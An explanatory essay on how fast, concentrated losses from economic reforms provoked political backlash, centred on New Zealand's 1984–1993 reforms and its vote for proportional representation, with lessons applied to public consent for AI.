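# Rapid economic reforms, their political backlash, and public consent for AI

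## How rapid change can lose public consent

Economic reforms and new technologies often make a country richer on average but some of its people poorer. From the mid-1980s, several governments made such reforms very quickly. New Zealand removed subsidies and import controls within a few years of 1984, Poland and Russia freed most prices almost overnight after communism fell, East Germany adopted West Germany's currency and laws within months, and the United States gave Chinese exporters secure access to its market around 2001. Some form of backlash followed each time, meaning a political reaction that punishes the people voters hold responsible for a change, or that tries to stop, reverse or restrict the change itself.

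These cases raise the question of whether a change that makes a country richer on average can lose the public's consent because its losses come fast and fall on a few people. The question now applies to artificial intelligence, which companies and governments are racing to develop and which can do a growing share of paid work.

Losses are concentrated when they fall heavily on identifiable groups or places while the gains spread thinly over everyone else. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 made little difference to most American workers, but a minority lost a great deal. *Populism and the Economics of Globalization* (Rodrik 2017) collects the main estimates. One is that the agreement raised welfare in the United States as a whole by 0.08 percent. Another is that wages in the American industries that lost the most protection grew 17 percentage points less over the 1990s than wages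 in industries that had none to lose.

### The argument applied to AI

The case for expecting the same of AI runs through five premises.

1. AI displaces many workers quickly, faster than they can find comparable work.
2. The losses are concentrated in particular occupations, places or age groups.
3. The people who lose blame AI or the companies that make it, and not immigrants, foreign trade or the government of the day.
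4. They have political means, such as votes, lawsuits, strikes or local planning rules, and enough allies to make them count.
5. The result restricts AI itself. It does not stop at unemployment benefits, say, or a change of government that leaves AI alone.

If all five premises hold, fast and concentrated job losses lead the public to withdraw its consent for AI development. Each premise depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, given the earlier ones, should put the chance that all five hold at about 33 percent. That is the chance of AI losing consent by this route only. People could also turn against it because they fear the technology, or because a data center has raised their electricity bill.

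Evidence on job losses so far is mixed, and forecasts rest mostly on exposure, meaning how much AI could affect a given job. The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation*, an essay by the foreign-policy analyst Jeremy Shapiro, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, roughly half of them to possible harm. The estimate covers what could happen to tasks and gives no date. It also fits poorly with the second premise, because losses across about 30 percent of all jobs would not be concentrated. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, stresses this breadth. Industrial machines took over a limited set of manual tasks, and people moved to work that needed more thought, but a general-purpose system that does the thinking may leave them no such work to move to. Breadth would add to the number of losers. It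 could also make them harder to organize, because scattered former paralegals and copywriters lack the common grievance and meeting place of a town that loses its one factory.

It is even harder to predict what people will blame. Most studies attribute the bulk of the fall in American manufacturing employment to automation and a smaller part to imports, yet Rodrik observed in 2017 that populist politicians campaigned against trade and not automation. He was writing before AI became an election issue, but his explanation is still relevant. He argues that people object more to unfair results than to unequal ones. He imagines several ways a business owner, Harry, could put his competitor John out of business. John's loss is the same in each case, but few people mind if Harry works harder and invents better products, or finds a cheaper supplier in Germany. Many do mind if he outsources to a factory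 in Bangladesh that runs twelve-hour shifts in hazardous conditions, because John isn't allowed to compete that way at home.

AI could fall on either side of that line. An accounting firm that buys better software looks like Harry the inventor. A company that trains a model on illustrators' pictures without paying them, and then sells competing pictures, looks more like the Harry who gets round the rules. So the third premise depends on how AI takes jobs as well as how many.

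### Legitimacy, consent and mandate

Public consent means enough continuing acceptance for a policy or technology to go ahead without being blocked by votes, laws or protests. Legitimacy is narrower. It is the public's acceptance that those who made a decision had the right to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive use of the word from a normative one. In the descriptive use, which follows the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe in its right to rule. In the normative use, it is legitimate only if something justifies its power, whatever people believe. Predicting a backlash calls for the descriptive use, since people act on what they believe. The two uses are still connected. The political theorist David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of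 the people under it, so a government can lose legitimacy by breaking standards its citizens already hold.

A decision can be legitimate without being popular. Someone who thinks a new tax is foolish but pays it because parliament passed it properly consents to the procedure while disapproving of the result. Political scientists call this losers' consent, and democracies depend on it because nearly every vote leaves some people on the losing side.

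People seem to become less willing to consent as their losses accumulate. Kern, Marien and Muradova, in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums, on divorce law, the voting age and a constitutional article about women's place in the home. After each vote, the researchers told participants, at random, that the majority had agreed or disagreed with them. With each loss, participants became less willing to accept the decision and less likely to see the procedure as legitimate. Those who lost all three votes also thought less of the political system as a whole. The votes had no real consequences, so we can't infer much from the size of the effect about how people respond to unemployment. But the pattern suggests that workers whose towns have already lost jobs to imports and robots may be less willing to accept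 losses from AI.

Experiments suggest that a fair procedure can partly make up for a bad result. *Process vs. Outcome?* pools twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants, in which people judged participatory decisions fairer than decisions by elected representatives alone. *The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy* examines the siting of wind turbines, a case closer to that of data centers. Limiting public input, or handing control to the state government, lowered perceived legitimacy whether or not respondents knew the final decision. This effect was about half as large as that of getting the decision they wanted. Consultation helps, but it may not be enough to keep the consent of people who suffer a serious loss.

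A mandate is the authority a government gets from having told voters beforehand what it would do. *Mandates and Democracy*, by the political scientist Susan Stokes, describes how often Latin American presidents of the 1980s and 1990s governed without one. Alberto Fujimori campaigned in Peru against sudden price increases and, ten days after taking office, imposed the largest in recent memory. Stokes counts New Zealand's government of the 1980s among those that reversed their economic pledges. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Guillermo O'Donnell held that presidents who ignore their promises have stopped representing anyone. Jorge Domínguez thought democracy could correct itself, since voters pass judgment at the next election, and Fujimori was re-elected. Stokes takes a position between them, arguing that good governments sometimes break promises for their constituents' benefit,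 but that bad ones can break promises too, and voters often struggle to tell which they have.

Whether voters accept reforms they did not vote for seems to depend a good deal on the results. Johnson and Ryu (2010), in *Repudiating or Rewarding Neoliberalism?*, studied 78 presidential elections in 18 Latin American countries and found that when a president had broken a campaign promise, voters punished a bad economy more severely and rewarded a good one more generously. A government can therefore reform without a mandate and keep its support if the economy does well, but it risks a heavier defeat if the economy does badly. AI companies do not stand for election, so nobody has a mandate for what they build unless a party campaigns on AI and wins.

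### Two votes on a reform

Even when the public gets to vote, uncertainty about who will lose can defeat a reform that most people would have liked, or pass one that most people come to regret. The economists Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed both possibilities in *Resistance to Reform*, and both can be illustrated with a population of 100.

Take a reform that would leave 60 people better off by 1 each and 40 people worse off by 1 each, a net gain of 20. Forty of the winners already work in the industry that will expand, and they know they will gain. The other 60 voters work in the industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will move across successfully and gain 1, and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each therefore expects

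(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it and everyone knows that they would. Call this the rejected reform. The voters are neither timid nor confused. They care only about their average prospects, and their average prospects are bad.

Now let all 100 voters be alike beforehand. Forty of them will gain 10 and 60 will lose 5. Each expects

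(40 × 10 − 60 × 5) / 100 = +1

and the reform passes unanimously. Afterwards 60 people find themselves worse off by 5 and object. Call this the regretted reform. Fernandez and Rodrik's own version is less stark, with a tenth of voters certain to gain and the rest expecting a gain of only 0.015 each, but there too a majority, 70 percent, ends up losing.

Wrongly rejecting a reform is a longer-lasting mistake than wrongly adopting one. When voters reject a reform, nobody finds out who would have gained, so the next vote goes the same way. If they adopt it, people learn whether they gained or lost and can repeal it. Over time this favors the status quo. The bias can be stronger when voters expect a repeal, because they may decide that retraining for a temporary change isn't worthwhile and so oppose the reform from the start.

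In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, this uncertainty arises because a worker in the shrinking industry must pay a fixed training cost, θ, before she discovers her personal cost of moving, c. She then moves if c is smaller than the wage gap between the industries, w. If c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and C, training is worth w²/(2C) to her on average, so nobody trains until the gap reaches √(2Cθ). With C = 2 and θ = 0.25, that happens at a gap of 1. Half the people who train then find that moving is worthwhile, and the other half have wasted their money. A typist in 1985 or a translator today could face the same problem, because the only way to learn whether you would do well in another occupation is to try it.

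The model can support either fast or gradual reform, because nobody knows in advance whether people will come to support a reform they first opposed or regret one they first accepted. People retrain only if a reform is large enough to make it worthwhile, which favors bold reform, though less so if people dislike risk, since a larger reform is also a larger gamble. Fernandez and Rodrik also point to South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's firmest defender. Roger Douglas, the finance minister who led New Zealand's reforms, argued for moving fast. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland saw more merit in stages, which let people learn from one step before they commit to the next.

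AI more closely resembles the regretted reform, except that companies can deploy it without a vote. Uncertain people therefore have no chance to refuse, and the losers cannot later be reminded that everyone, including them, had agreed. Many people do seem to expect the losses to fall on others. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62 percent of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on their own job.

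### Why winners seldom compensate losers

In the regretted reform, the winners gain 400 in total and the losers lose 300, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A levy of 8 on each of the 40 winners would raise 320, or 5.33 for each of the 60 losers. Each winner would then be 2 better off than before the reform, and each loser 0.33 better off. Any levy above 7.50 and below 10 would leave everyone better off. Compensation could also make everyone better off under the rejected reform. A levy of 0.70 on each of its 60 winners would raise 42, or 1.05 for each of the 40 losers, leaving each winner 0.30 better off and each loser 0.05 better off. All 100 people would vote for this package if they believed the compensation would be paid.

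The uncertain voters have good reason to doubt the promise. If the rejected reform were in place, its winners would outnumber its losers 60 to 40 and could vote to keep their money. The uncertain voters expect this, so they still vote no. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the incentive to make a promise beforehand disappears afterwards. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu traces many inefficient policies to the same problem, that people in power cannot bind their own future actions because no outside authority can enforce the bargain. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test in which groups generally reached better outcomes when their members had more ways to commit themselves.

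The regretted reform looks safer because the losers have the majority. As long as they can credibly threaten repeal, a winner would rather pay 8 in compensation than lose 10. In a column for Project Syndicate, Rodrik (2017) argues that beneficiaries may stop caring about their promises because reversal would now hurt everybody, or because the balance of power has shifted toward them. The losers' 60 votes out of 100 count for less if the 40 winners now fund the campaigns, or if repeal would wreck an economy that has come to rely on the reform.

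American trade policy is the standard example. The United States attached some form of help for displaced workers to practically every trade agreement it signed, mostly through Trade Adjustment Assistance. Ronald Reagan's administration cut the program's weekly payments in 1981, and a 2012 evaluation that Rodrik cites found that participants were worse off than comparable workers who had not taken part. He also argues that unions strong enough to win meaningful compensation would have been strong enough to block or reshape the agreements themselves. He says Western Europe did better because employers and workers had already agreed on general unemployment insurance and retraining, which displaced workers could use without proving that trade was the cause.

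Compensation is also expensive. Taxes and benefits change how people behave, and one common estimate puts the resulting waste at 40 cents for each dollar raised. At that rate, covering the losers' 300 in the regretted reform would cost the winners 420, more than the 400 they gained. The winners come out ahead only if the waste is below a third of the money raised. Compensation becomes harder as trade liberalization proceeds. The efficiency gain from removing a tariff grows with the square of the tariff, while the income shifted between groups grows roughly in proportion to it, so removing small tariffs brings small gains and comparatively large transfers. In Rodrik's simulations, the losses per dollar of net gain rise from about 5 dollars when the tariff is 40 percent to more than 70 when it is 3 percent. Other estimates are less pessimistic. In one model of the American economy, the gains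 from trade would have been about 15 percent larger if redistribution had cost nothing, a reduction too small to justify giving up on compensation.

Compensating people who lose out may be more affordable with AI than with late trade agreements. If AI raises output as much as its developers expect, the gains will be large relative to the losses, and a modest tax could cover those losses. The bigger worry is whether promises of compensation are credible. Carvalho describes a scenario, which he presents as a tail risk, where the owners of AI no longer need many workers, taxpayers or soldiers and so have no incentive to support measures such as a universal basic income. Promises that take effect only after displacement are least reliable in that scenario. Payments made in advance, or ownership shares that people already hold, would be harder to take back.

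### Polanyi's double movement

The models above treat backlash as a matter of votes and payoffs, but the economic historian Karl Polanyi took a broader view. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that markets had been subordinate to social and political institutions for most of history, and that nineteenth-century liberals tried to reverse the relationship by leaving labor, land and money to self-regulating markets. In Polanyi's view, none of the three is really a commodity. Labor is inseparable from people's lives, and they resist when its price collapses. He called the result a double movement, in which markets expand and a countermovement demands protection from them. In his words, which Shapiro quotes, "Society protected itself against the perils inherent in a self-regulating market system."

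Polanyi's evidence came largely from England, where late nineteenth-century parliaments passed a series of protective laws, often with the votes of politicians who favored free markets and detested socialism. He took this as a sign that the reaction was spontaneous and owed little to any collectivist plot. He also cited the gold standard between the wars, which forced governments to respond to an economic slump with austerity. He argued that this helped the Nazis take power in Germany.

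Shapiro applies Polanyi's scheme to AI and concludes that speed without social protection causes a backlash, which then weakens the state that was trying to win the race. He regards some kind of disruption as nearly certain but its exact nature as unpredictable. This unpredictability is also the main objection to Polanyi, since a theory that predicts a reaction but not its timing or direction is hard to test and of limited use for planning.

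Protections against the harms of the market have historically come after long delays. Goodwin (2025), in *Radical (re) readings of Polanyi*, notes that most of the protective measures Polanyi lists date from the 1860s to the 1880s, some decades after the market system took shape, by which time an economic depression had made matters worse. By the mid-nineteenth century, Londoners widely regarded their private water companies as chaotic and a danger to health, but the fight for public control came to a head only after the city got a county council in 1889.

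The political direction of a backlash is also hard to predict. European governments, except Britain's, answered the fall in grain prices of the 1870s and 1880s with tariffs. American farmers formed a populist movement against the gold standard and lost. After 1918 the reaction to similar pressures produced both communists and fascists, and after 1945 it produced the welfare state. In Goodwin's reading, countermovements have no fixed politics. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *A Triple Movement*, finds that the recent crisis had much the same structure as that of the 1930s but a strikingly different political response. As a partial rule, Rodrik suggests that shocks people experience as immigration tend to feed the populist right, while shocks that arrive as trade, finance and foreign investment tend to feed the left. It isn't obvious which kind of shock AI resembles.

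Polanyi was explaining Europe between the 1830s and the 1930s and, as Goodwin points out, did not present the double movement as a universal law. Read that way, his account gives some support to the fourth premise, that people who lose heavily find political means, and almost none to the fifth. A countermovement that taxed AI companies to pay for pensions would fit his description as well as one that banned data centers. Protective laws passed thirty years after machines are introduced can soften their effects, but by then the public may have few decisions left to consent to.

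## New Zealand's reforms and the vote to change the electoral system

*Remaking New Zealand's economic policy* describes how, between 1984 and 1993, New Zealand went from having one of the most regulated economies outside the communist bloc to having one of the most liberal in the rich world. A Labour government began the reforms, and the conservative National Party continued them. Voters threw out the Labour government, nearly threw out the National one, and then abolished the electoral system under which both had governed. New Zealand was a settled democracy of three and a half million people, so the collapse of a state cannot explain the backlash there, as it might in Russia.

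### From a currency crisis to Rogernomics

Robert Muldoon, National's prime minister until 1984, was also finance minister. He froze almost all prices for nearly two years, ran large budget deficits and refused to devalue the currency. When he called an early election for July 1984, currency dealers expected Labour to win and devalue, so they sold New Zealand dollars. Labour won, but Muldoon was still formally in office and at first refused the incoming government's instruction to devalue. He gave in when his colleagues threatened to ask the governor-general to dismiss him, and the dollar fell by 20 percent.

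Devaluation was not in Labour's manifesto. Before the election, the party's policy council had deadlocked between Roger Douglas, who wanted a 20 percent devaluation followed by market-led restructuring, and colleagues who wanted the government to lead the restructuring and consult widely. The deputy leader, Geoffrey Palmer, wrote a compromise that left out devaluation and said that structural change would be gradual and made by agreement. When the election was called early, his draft became party policy. David Lange, who became prime minister, later said that an unfinished argument had served as Labour's economic policy. Labour therefore had no mandate for most of what Douglas did as finance minister, although the crisis made decisive action popular at first.

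Douglas and his associates lifted controls on banking and foreign exchange, and in 1985 they let the dollar float. They abolished nearly all price controls, removed most farm subsidies, and replaced import licenses with tariffs, which they then cut. In 1986 they introduced a 10 percent goods and services tax on almost everything people bought, and used the revenue to cut income tax, mainly for people on higher incomes. The top rate eventually fell from 66 to 33 percent. Journalists called the program Rogernomics.

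From April 1987 the government also ran its trading businesses, including the post office, coal mines and forests, for profit. *Economic and Other Ideas Behind the New Zealand Reforms* (Easton, 1994), by the economist Brian Easton, a critic of the program, describes how the new corporations bought their assets from the government in exchange for shares and debt, so that each started with a balance sheet like a private firm's. Two ministers held the shares, set a target rate of return and appointed a board to meet it. The government was supposed to pay the corporations under contract for anything unprofitable it wanted them to do, but it rarely did. The old state firms had provided jobs as well as goods and services, but the corporations had no reason to keep workers they didn't need.

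### Douglas's case for speed

After leaving the cabinet, Douglas set out his reasoning in his 1993 book *Unfinished Business*, and Easton quotes its main rules. Douglas wrote that reformers should define their objectives and "move towards them in quantum leaps", because a government that goes a step at a time gives interest groups the chance to mobilize against it. They should not wait for consensus, which develops only after people have seen results. They should also keep going once they start, because opponents find a fast-moving target harder to hit. Douglas thought the danger in reform lay in uncertainty, which quick reform ends sooner, so he denied that speed makes reform riskier.

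In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, the rule about consensus fits a reform that voters reject even though most would have come to support it, but not one that they adopt and later regret. Douglas's confidence depended on his being right about the results.

Douglas (2023) makes a better argument for doing many things at once in *Timeless Wisdom*, which is that a large package lets a government offset each group's losses with gains for the same group elsewhere. Farmers are the best example. Government support for farming fell from NZ$1.2 billion in 1983 to NZ$206 million in 1990, according to an essay published by the Hoover Institution, an American think tank sympathetic to the reforms. Farmers accepted this, the essay argues, because lower tariffs made their equipment cheaper and better-run ports and railways cut the cost of exporting. Because this kind of compensation needs no separate promise,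 later governments have less opportunity to take it away. But it works only for people who gain enough from some reforms to make up for what they lose from others. A miner who lost his job could also buy cheaper imports, but they didn't replace his wage.

Easton's main objection is that the rules leave a reformer no way to discover a mistake, because they treat all opposition as people defending their privileges. His example is training. A small firm that pays to train a worker may lose him to a competitor that didn't pay, so in the late 1980s the Engineering Union was negotiating training schemes that covered its whole industry. In 1990 the Treasury recommended individual employment contracts, saying they were more likely to encourage training, and mentioned no disadvantages. The government adopted them the following year, and the industry-wide schemes largely lapsed. By 1994 people were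 complaining about a shortage of skills.

Douglas has defended his openness, if not his pace, telling the NZ Herald that no government had published as much before reforming. But a government can publish a plan without changing it in response to objections. Australia's Labor government opened its economy in the same years while negotiating with unions, and Easton finds in *Economic Reform* that Australia generally did better than New Zealand until the recession of the early 1990s. The comparison is only suggestive, because Australia also had different institutions and a different relationship between party and unions.

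### Who lost and who gained

The job losses came some years after the reforms began. In 1986 unemployment was 3.6 percent. After April 1987 the new state corporations made large numbers of workers redundant:

| State corporation | Redundancies |
|---|---|
| New Zealand Post | 8,000 |
| Forestry Corporation | 5,000 |
| Coal Corporation | 4,000 |
| Electricity Corporation | 3,000 |

Manufacturers cut about 76,000 jobs between 1987 and 1992, and by 1992 unemployment had reached 11 percent. Job losses in coal and forestry were concentrated in small towns with few other employers. Māori workers suffered more than most because so many worked in forestry, railways and factories. The Hoover essay reports that unemployment among Māori and Pacific Islanders later fell by 10 percentage points, which gives some idea of how high it had been.

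Poorer households also fell behind. Easton estimates that the number of people below the official 1970s poverty line rose by about 40 percent after the 1991 benefit cuts and the accompanying recession. Child poverty rose from 14 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 1994. The poorest 30 percent of New Zealanders took about twenty years to regain their 1980s living standards.

Over the seven years from 1984, the economies of the OECD, a group of rich countries, grew by 19.7 percent and Australia's grew by 16.8 percent, while New Zealand's shrank. Easton blames much of this on macroeconomic policy. The authorities fought inflation with high interest rates, which pushed up the newly floating dollar, so exporters became less competitive just as they lost subsidies and protection. Some economists concluded that the reforms were sound but came in the wrong order, and that the government should have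 freed the labor market first and the exchange rate last. Others, such as Hanke and Walters, replied that a government may need to start with whatever is politically easiest to be credible.

If Easton is right, New Zealand could have opened its economy with fewer job losses, but voters could not separate the effects of lower tariffs from those of higher interest rates. His argument does not vindicate the doctrine of speed, because a government that first passes whatever reforms it can will tend to order them by political convenience.

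Defenders of the reforms also have evidence. Inflation fell to around 1 percent, after being in double digits for most of the decade before 1984. Governments ran eight budget surpluses in a row from the mid-1990s after decades of deficits. By 1996 growth was above 4 percent, unemployment below 6 percent and public debt below 30 percent of national income, according to Reason's *The Perils of Success* (1996). Farming increased its share of the economy after losing its subsidies, and its productivity grew 6.3 percent a year for the first nine years, according to the Hoover essay.

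Some gains hardly appear in the national accounts. Once the government let traders import used cars from Japan, young New Zealanders who had ridden motorcycles could afford to drive, and motorcycle deaths and injuries fell by more than 75 percent. The benefit was large, but so widely spread that probably few people voted because of it.

Even the Hoover essay concludes that the reforms stopped New Zealand's relative decline without reversing it. The gains also came too late to help the politicians responsible, because the recovery began in about 1992, after voters had punished Labour and only a year before National sought re-election.

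### Labour's defeat and National's broken promise

Labour won re-election in August 1987 with 48.0 percent of the vote, up from 43 percent in 1984. This counts against any claim that New Zealanders opposed the reforms from the start, since voters had already lived with the floating dollar and the new tax. But the state corporations were only four months old and the stock market did not crash until October, so people voted before they had seen most of the losses.

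In its second term, Labour sold state businesses after saying that it was not preparing them for sale. Easton notes that most sales seem to have had no minimum price and usually only one or two bidders. The left-wing writer Bruce Jesson complained in *The Disintegration of a Labour Tradition* that New Zealand had carried out in months what took Britain years. Lange and Douglas fell out over how much further to take the reforms, and Douglas lost his post in 1988. Some of Labour's left broke away and later helped form the Alliance party. In 1990 Labour's vote fell to 35.1 percent and National won with 47.8 percent.

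During the campaign, National's leader, Jim Bolger, had promised to abolish Labour's surtax on state pensions. His former colleague Winston Peters recalled the pledge as "no ifs no buts no maybes" in Good Returns' *Watch My Lips Superannuitants* (2004). Labour's Michael Cullen, in Good Returns' *Promises worth nothing from National* (2004), said that National instead extended the surtax, froze the pension and raised the age at which people could claim it. Both men were attacking a rival party, but the Hoover essay also says that Bolger made a promise he couldn't afford and dropped it soon after taking office.

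Ruth Richardson, National's finance minister, announced cuts to welfare benefits within two months of taking office, and they took effect in April 1991. Adult unemployment benefits fell by 7 to 10 percent, sickness benefits by 3 to 10 percent, and benefits for widows and single parents by 8 to 16 percent, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Fourth National Government welfare reforms*. National also abolished the universal family benefit and tightened eligibility rules. In all, the changes cut welfare spending by NZ$1.275 billion a year. Richardson's first budget, in 1991, which she called the "mother of all budgets", extended charges for public services, including hospitals. The Employment Contracts Act of the same year replaced collective wage agreements with contracts between employers and individual workers, and made it much harder for unions to operate.

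Richardson's defense was that she had inherited an emergency. In *Economic Record 1990-1993*, she lists a deep recession, a state-owned bank that needed a bailout, a credit downgrade and a deficit heading for more than NZ$5 billion, and adds that voters had not known about much of this before the election. She also wanted a wider gap between benefits and wages to give people more reason to take a job. These reasons explain why National had to save money, but not its choice of whose incomes to cut. Easton points out that the government cut the incomes of the poorest when it could have raised taxes on better-off people, who had already gained from the tax cuts. Within three years, the income of households that relied on welfare fell from 72 to 58 percent of the national average.

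So many patients refused to pay a new charge for staying in a public hospital that it raised little money, and the government dropped it. In 1993 the leaders of ten major churches published statements urging the government to address poverty. The program also went further than most National supporters had expected, according to *The Bolger and Key years*, an entry in Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia. Muldoon resigned his seat in protest. Peters, whom Bolger had sacked from the cabinet, founded a populist party, New Zealand First.

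At the 1993 election National's vote fell to 35.1 percent, almost exactly the share Labour had received in its defeat three years earlier. Each party had lost about 13 points after one term in which it cut deeper than voters expected. That fits Johnson and Ryu's finding from Latin America that voters punish a bad economy more heavily when a government has also broken its promises. But National stayed in office. The official results, which Riambau, Stillman and Boe-Gibson (2017), in *What Determines Preferences for an Electoral System*, reproduce, show how:

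| Party | Share of vote, 1993 | Seats (of 99) | Position on proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 35.1% | 50 | Against |
| Labour | 34.7% | 45 | Ambiguous |
| Alliance | 18.2% | 2 | For |
| New Zealand First | 8.4% | 2 | For |

More than a quarter of voters chose one of the two new parties, which together won four seats. A proportional share would have been about 26.

### How a minority could govern alone

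In *Social Choice in a Pluralitarian Democracy* (1998), the political scientist Jack Nagel uses New Zealand's electoral system to explain why a labor party began a free-market program, why the program went further than in other democracies, and how it survived a change of government. New Zealand then used plurality voting, or first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins, even without a majority. The country also had no upper house, no states and no single written constitution, so whoever controlled a majority in parliament could pass nearly anything.

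Plurality voting regularly gave that control to a party with a minority of the vote. Nagel (2012) calculates in *Evaluating Democracy in New Zealand under MMP* that in the six elections from 1978 to 1993, the winning party never received half the vote and averaged 42.1 percent. In 1990 National won about 69 percent of the seats with 47.8 percent of the vote.

The winning party was a coalition of factions. Suppose a party wins 44 percent of the vote and 55 of 100 seats. A faction with 28 of those seats can decide the party's position, and if the party then votes together, the faction decides the law. If each faction's share of the party's voters matches its share of the party's seats, those 28 members represent about 22 percent of the electorate. A smaller faction can do the same by trading support, backing what another faction cares about most in return for control of economic policy. Labour's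 left, for instance, got a ban on nuclear-armed ships, which may have made Douglas's program easier to accept. Nagel calls this minorities rule and thinks it explains how economic liberalizers enacted a "frequently unpopular programme" through one-party governments.

Voters can usually reverse such a government's policies at the next election. But in New Zealand the only other party that could win also had a liberalizing finance minister, so people who voted against Rogernomics in 1990 got further reforms of the same kind. A third party that opposed the reforms could win hundreds of thousands of votes but almost no seats.

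Nagel tests the argument by finding the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters to the left and right and whose preferred position would beat any other in a head-to-head vote. He lines up the parties from left to right on economic policy and adds up their votes, starting from the left. The party whose votes take the total past 50 percent is the median voter's party. From 1978 to 1990 this was always Social Credit or its successor, the Democrats, a small center party that never governed. In 1993 it was Labour, which lost the election.

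The test assumes that people vote according to their economic views, which is doubtful for Social Credit because it attracted many protest votes. It also gives the same result for 1978 and 1981, when Muldoon was expanding controls. So the electoral system explains how a government could impose a radical program against the median voter's wishes, but not why it chose this one. The test also doesn't show that most voters opposed every part of the program. Easton, writing in 1994, thought that the public had absorbed the market reforms of 1984 to 1987 and barely noticed the reorganization of government departments, but remained sceptical of or hostile to the welfare reforms.

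### Why the referendum passed

The campaign to change the electoral system began before the reforms. In 1978 and 1981, Labour won more votes than National but lost both elections, so it promised an independent inquiry into the voting rules. The Royal Commission on the Electoral System reported in 1986 and recommended mixed-member proportional representation, or MMP, the system used in Germany. Under MMP, each voter has one vote for a local representative and one for a party, and seats from party lists top up the local ones until each party's total matches its share of the party vote. A party qualifies for list seats if it wins 5 percent of the party vote or one local seat.

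Neither large party wanted to change the electoral system. Lange promised a binding referendum on it in a television debate during the 1987 campaign. Most observers regard the promise as a slip. Labour won and did not hold the referendum. In 1990 National promised one, partly to embarrass Labour, and Labour did the same.

National kept its promise, but the vote it held in September 1992 was non-binding, which gave the old system a second chance. It asked whether people wanted to change the system and which of four alternatives they preferred. Only 55 percent of voters took part, but 84.7 percent of them chose change, and about two-thirds picked MMP. Nagel reports in *New Zealanders Choose PR* that many people saw the result as expressing anger at politicians.

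The binding vote between MMP and first past the post took place on the day of the 1993 election. Parliament had attached an increase from 99 to 120 members to MMP alone, so its opponents could campaign against having more politicians. A business-funded group opposing MMP spent at least eight times as much as MMP's supporters. Its leader was Peter Shirtcliffe, chairman of Telecom, the country's largest company and a former state business. Like many executives, he feared that MMP would give the Alliance and New Zealand First the power to roll back the economic reforms. MMP's lead in the polls almost disappeared, but it won by 53.9 to 46.1 percent, with about 1.9 million votes cast on a turnout of 85 percent.

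Riambau and colleagues studied what decided the result, using the votes at all 4,273 polling stations. Their main analysis matched 3,244 of the stations to census data on the people living nearby. The election was on the same day, so they could compare each station's votes for parties with its votes for MMP. Party interest was the main driver. Support for MMP was lowest where National was strong and highest where the Alliance was strong. National's supporters had reason to fear a proportional parliament, since most of the smaller parties were on the left and could have joined Labour in a permanent majority.

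A neighborhood's politics might reflect something else about its residents, so the researchers also compared voters from different electoral districts who used the same polling station, at 150 stations. These voters probably lived in similar streets, but their districts had different political histories. At one station, 51 percent of voters from the Tongariro district chose MMP, against 36 percent of those from King Country, where National's lead over Labour in 1990 had been much larger. There were exceptions, including a church hall where voters from the district with the larger National lead were more likely to choose MMP. On average, though, support for MMP within the same station was about 1.3 percentage points lower for each extra 10 points of National lead.

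The researchers used a survey with 1,296 usable responses to study voters' motives. About a third of respondents said they were often or always angry about the economy. Among strong National supporters, those who were angry were seven percentage points more likely to vote for MMP, against their party's interest. The researchers conclude that anger about the economy probably tipped a close result.

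Their numbers don't quite support that. If a third of voters had each been seven points less likely to choose MMP, its share would have fallen by about 2.4 points, to roughly 51.5 percent, and it would still have won. Once the researchers allow for people's feelings about the parties and their views on how elections should work, the effect of anger among all respondents shrinks to about two points for each step on a five-step scale, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The effect persists only among right-leaning voters.

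But this calculation probably understates the effect of the reforms, because it counts only anger that party loyalty doesn't explain. Many people who supported MMP to help the Alliance had left Labour because of Rogernomics, and others had left National for New Zealand First after 1990. The study attributes their votes to party interest. Without the reforms, the Alliance and New Zealand First would have had fewer supporters, and MMP might not have won.

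The economic reforms were only one of several causes of the vote to change the electoral system. The skewed elections of 1978 and 1981 led to the Royal Commission, which gave reformers a detailed proposal with expert backing, and Lange's promise made a referendum a campaign issue. None of this was a reaction to Rogernomics. Voters' distrust mattered more later, when politicians who had already broken one promise of a referendum found it dangerous to break another. Nagel (1994), in *What Political Scientists Can Learn from the 1993 Electoral Reform*, attributes the result partly to a backlash against orthodox economic policies that governments had imposed. That seems to explain why a majority voted for a proposal the political establishment had tried to suppress. Support for MMP outlasted the anger, since 57 percent voted to keep it in another referendum in 2011.

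### What voters changed and what they kept

After the 1993 election, Bolger blamed reform fatigue for how close National had come to losing, and he removed Richardson as finance minister. National moved more cautiously from then on. Easton found little public demand in 1994 for a complete reversal, even though parties critical of the program had about 55 percent support in the polls.

MMP made it much harder to repeat the kind of rapid reform that began in 1984. In the first six elections under the new rules, no party won a majority, and governments had to bargain with smaller parties over almost every law. The parties that together could pass a bill had received an average of 49.8 percent of the vote, compared with 42.1 percent under the old system. The Hoover essay calls MMP "institutionally destructive of good government" because it makes decisive reform so difficult, but many people voted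 for it for that reason.

The Labour government of Helen Clark, elected in 1999, included some of the strongest opponents of the reforms. It raised the top rate of income tax from 33 to 39 percent, took Air New Zealand back into public ownership and replaced the Employment Contracts Act with a law more favorable to unions. The free-market Centre for Independent Studies (2015) saw the new employment law as the defining sign of a wider return to regulation. But Clark's government kept the independent central bank and the rules on public borrowing, did not restore farm subsidies, and froze tariffs on textiles and footwear instead of raising them.

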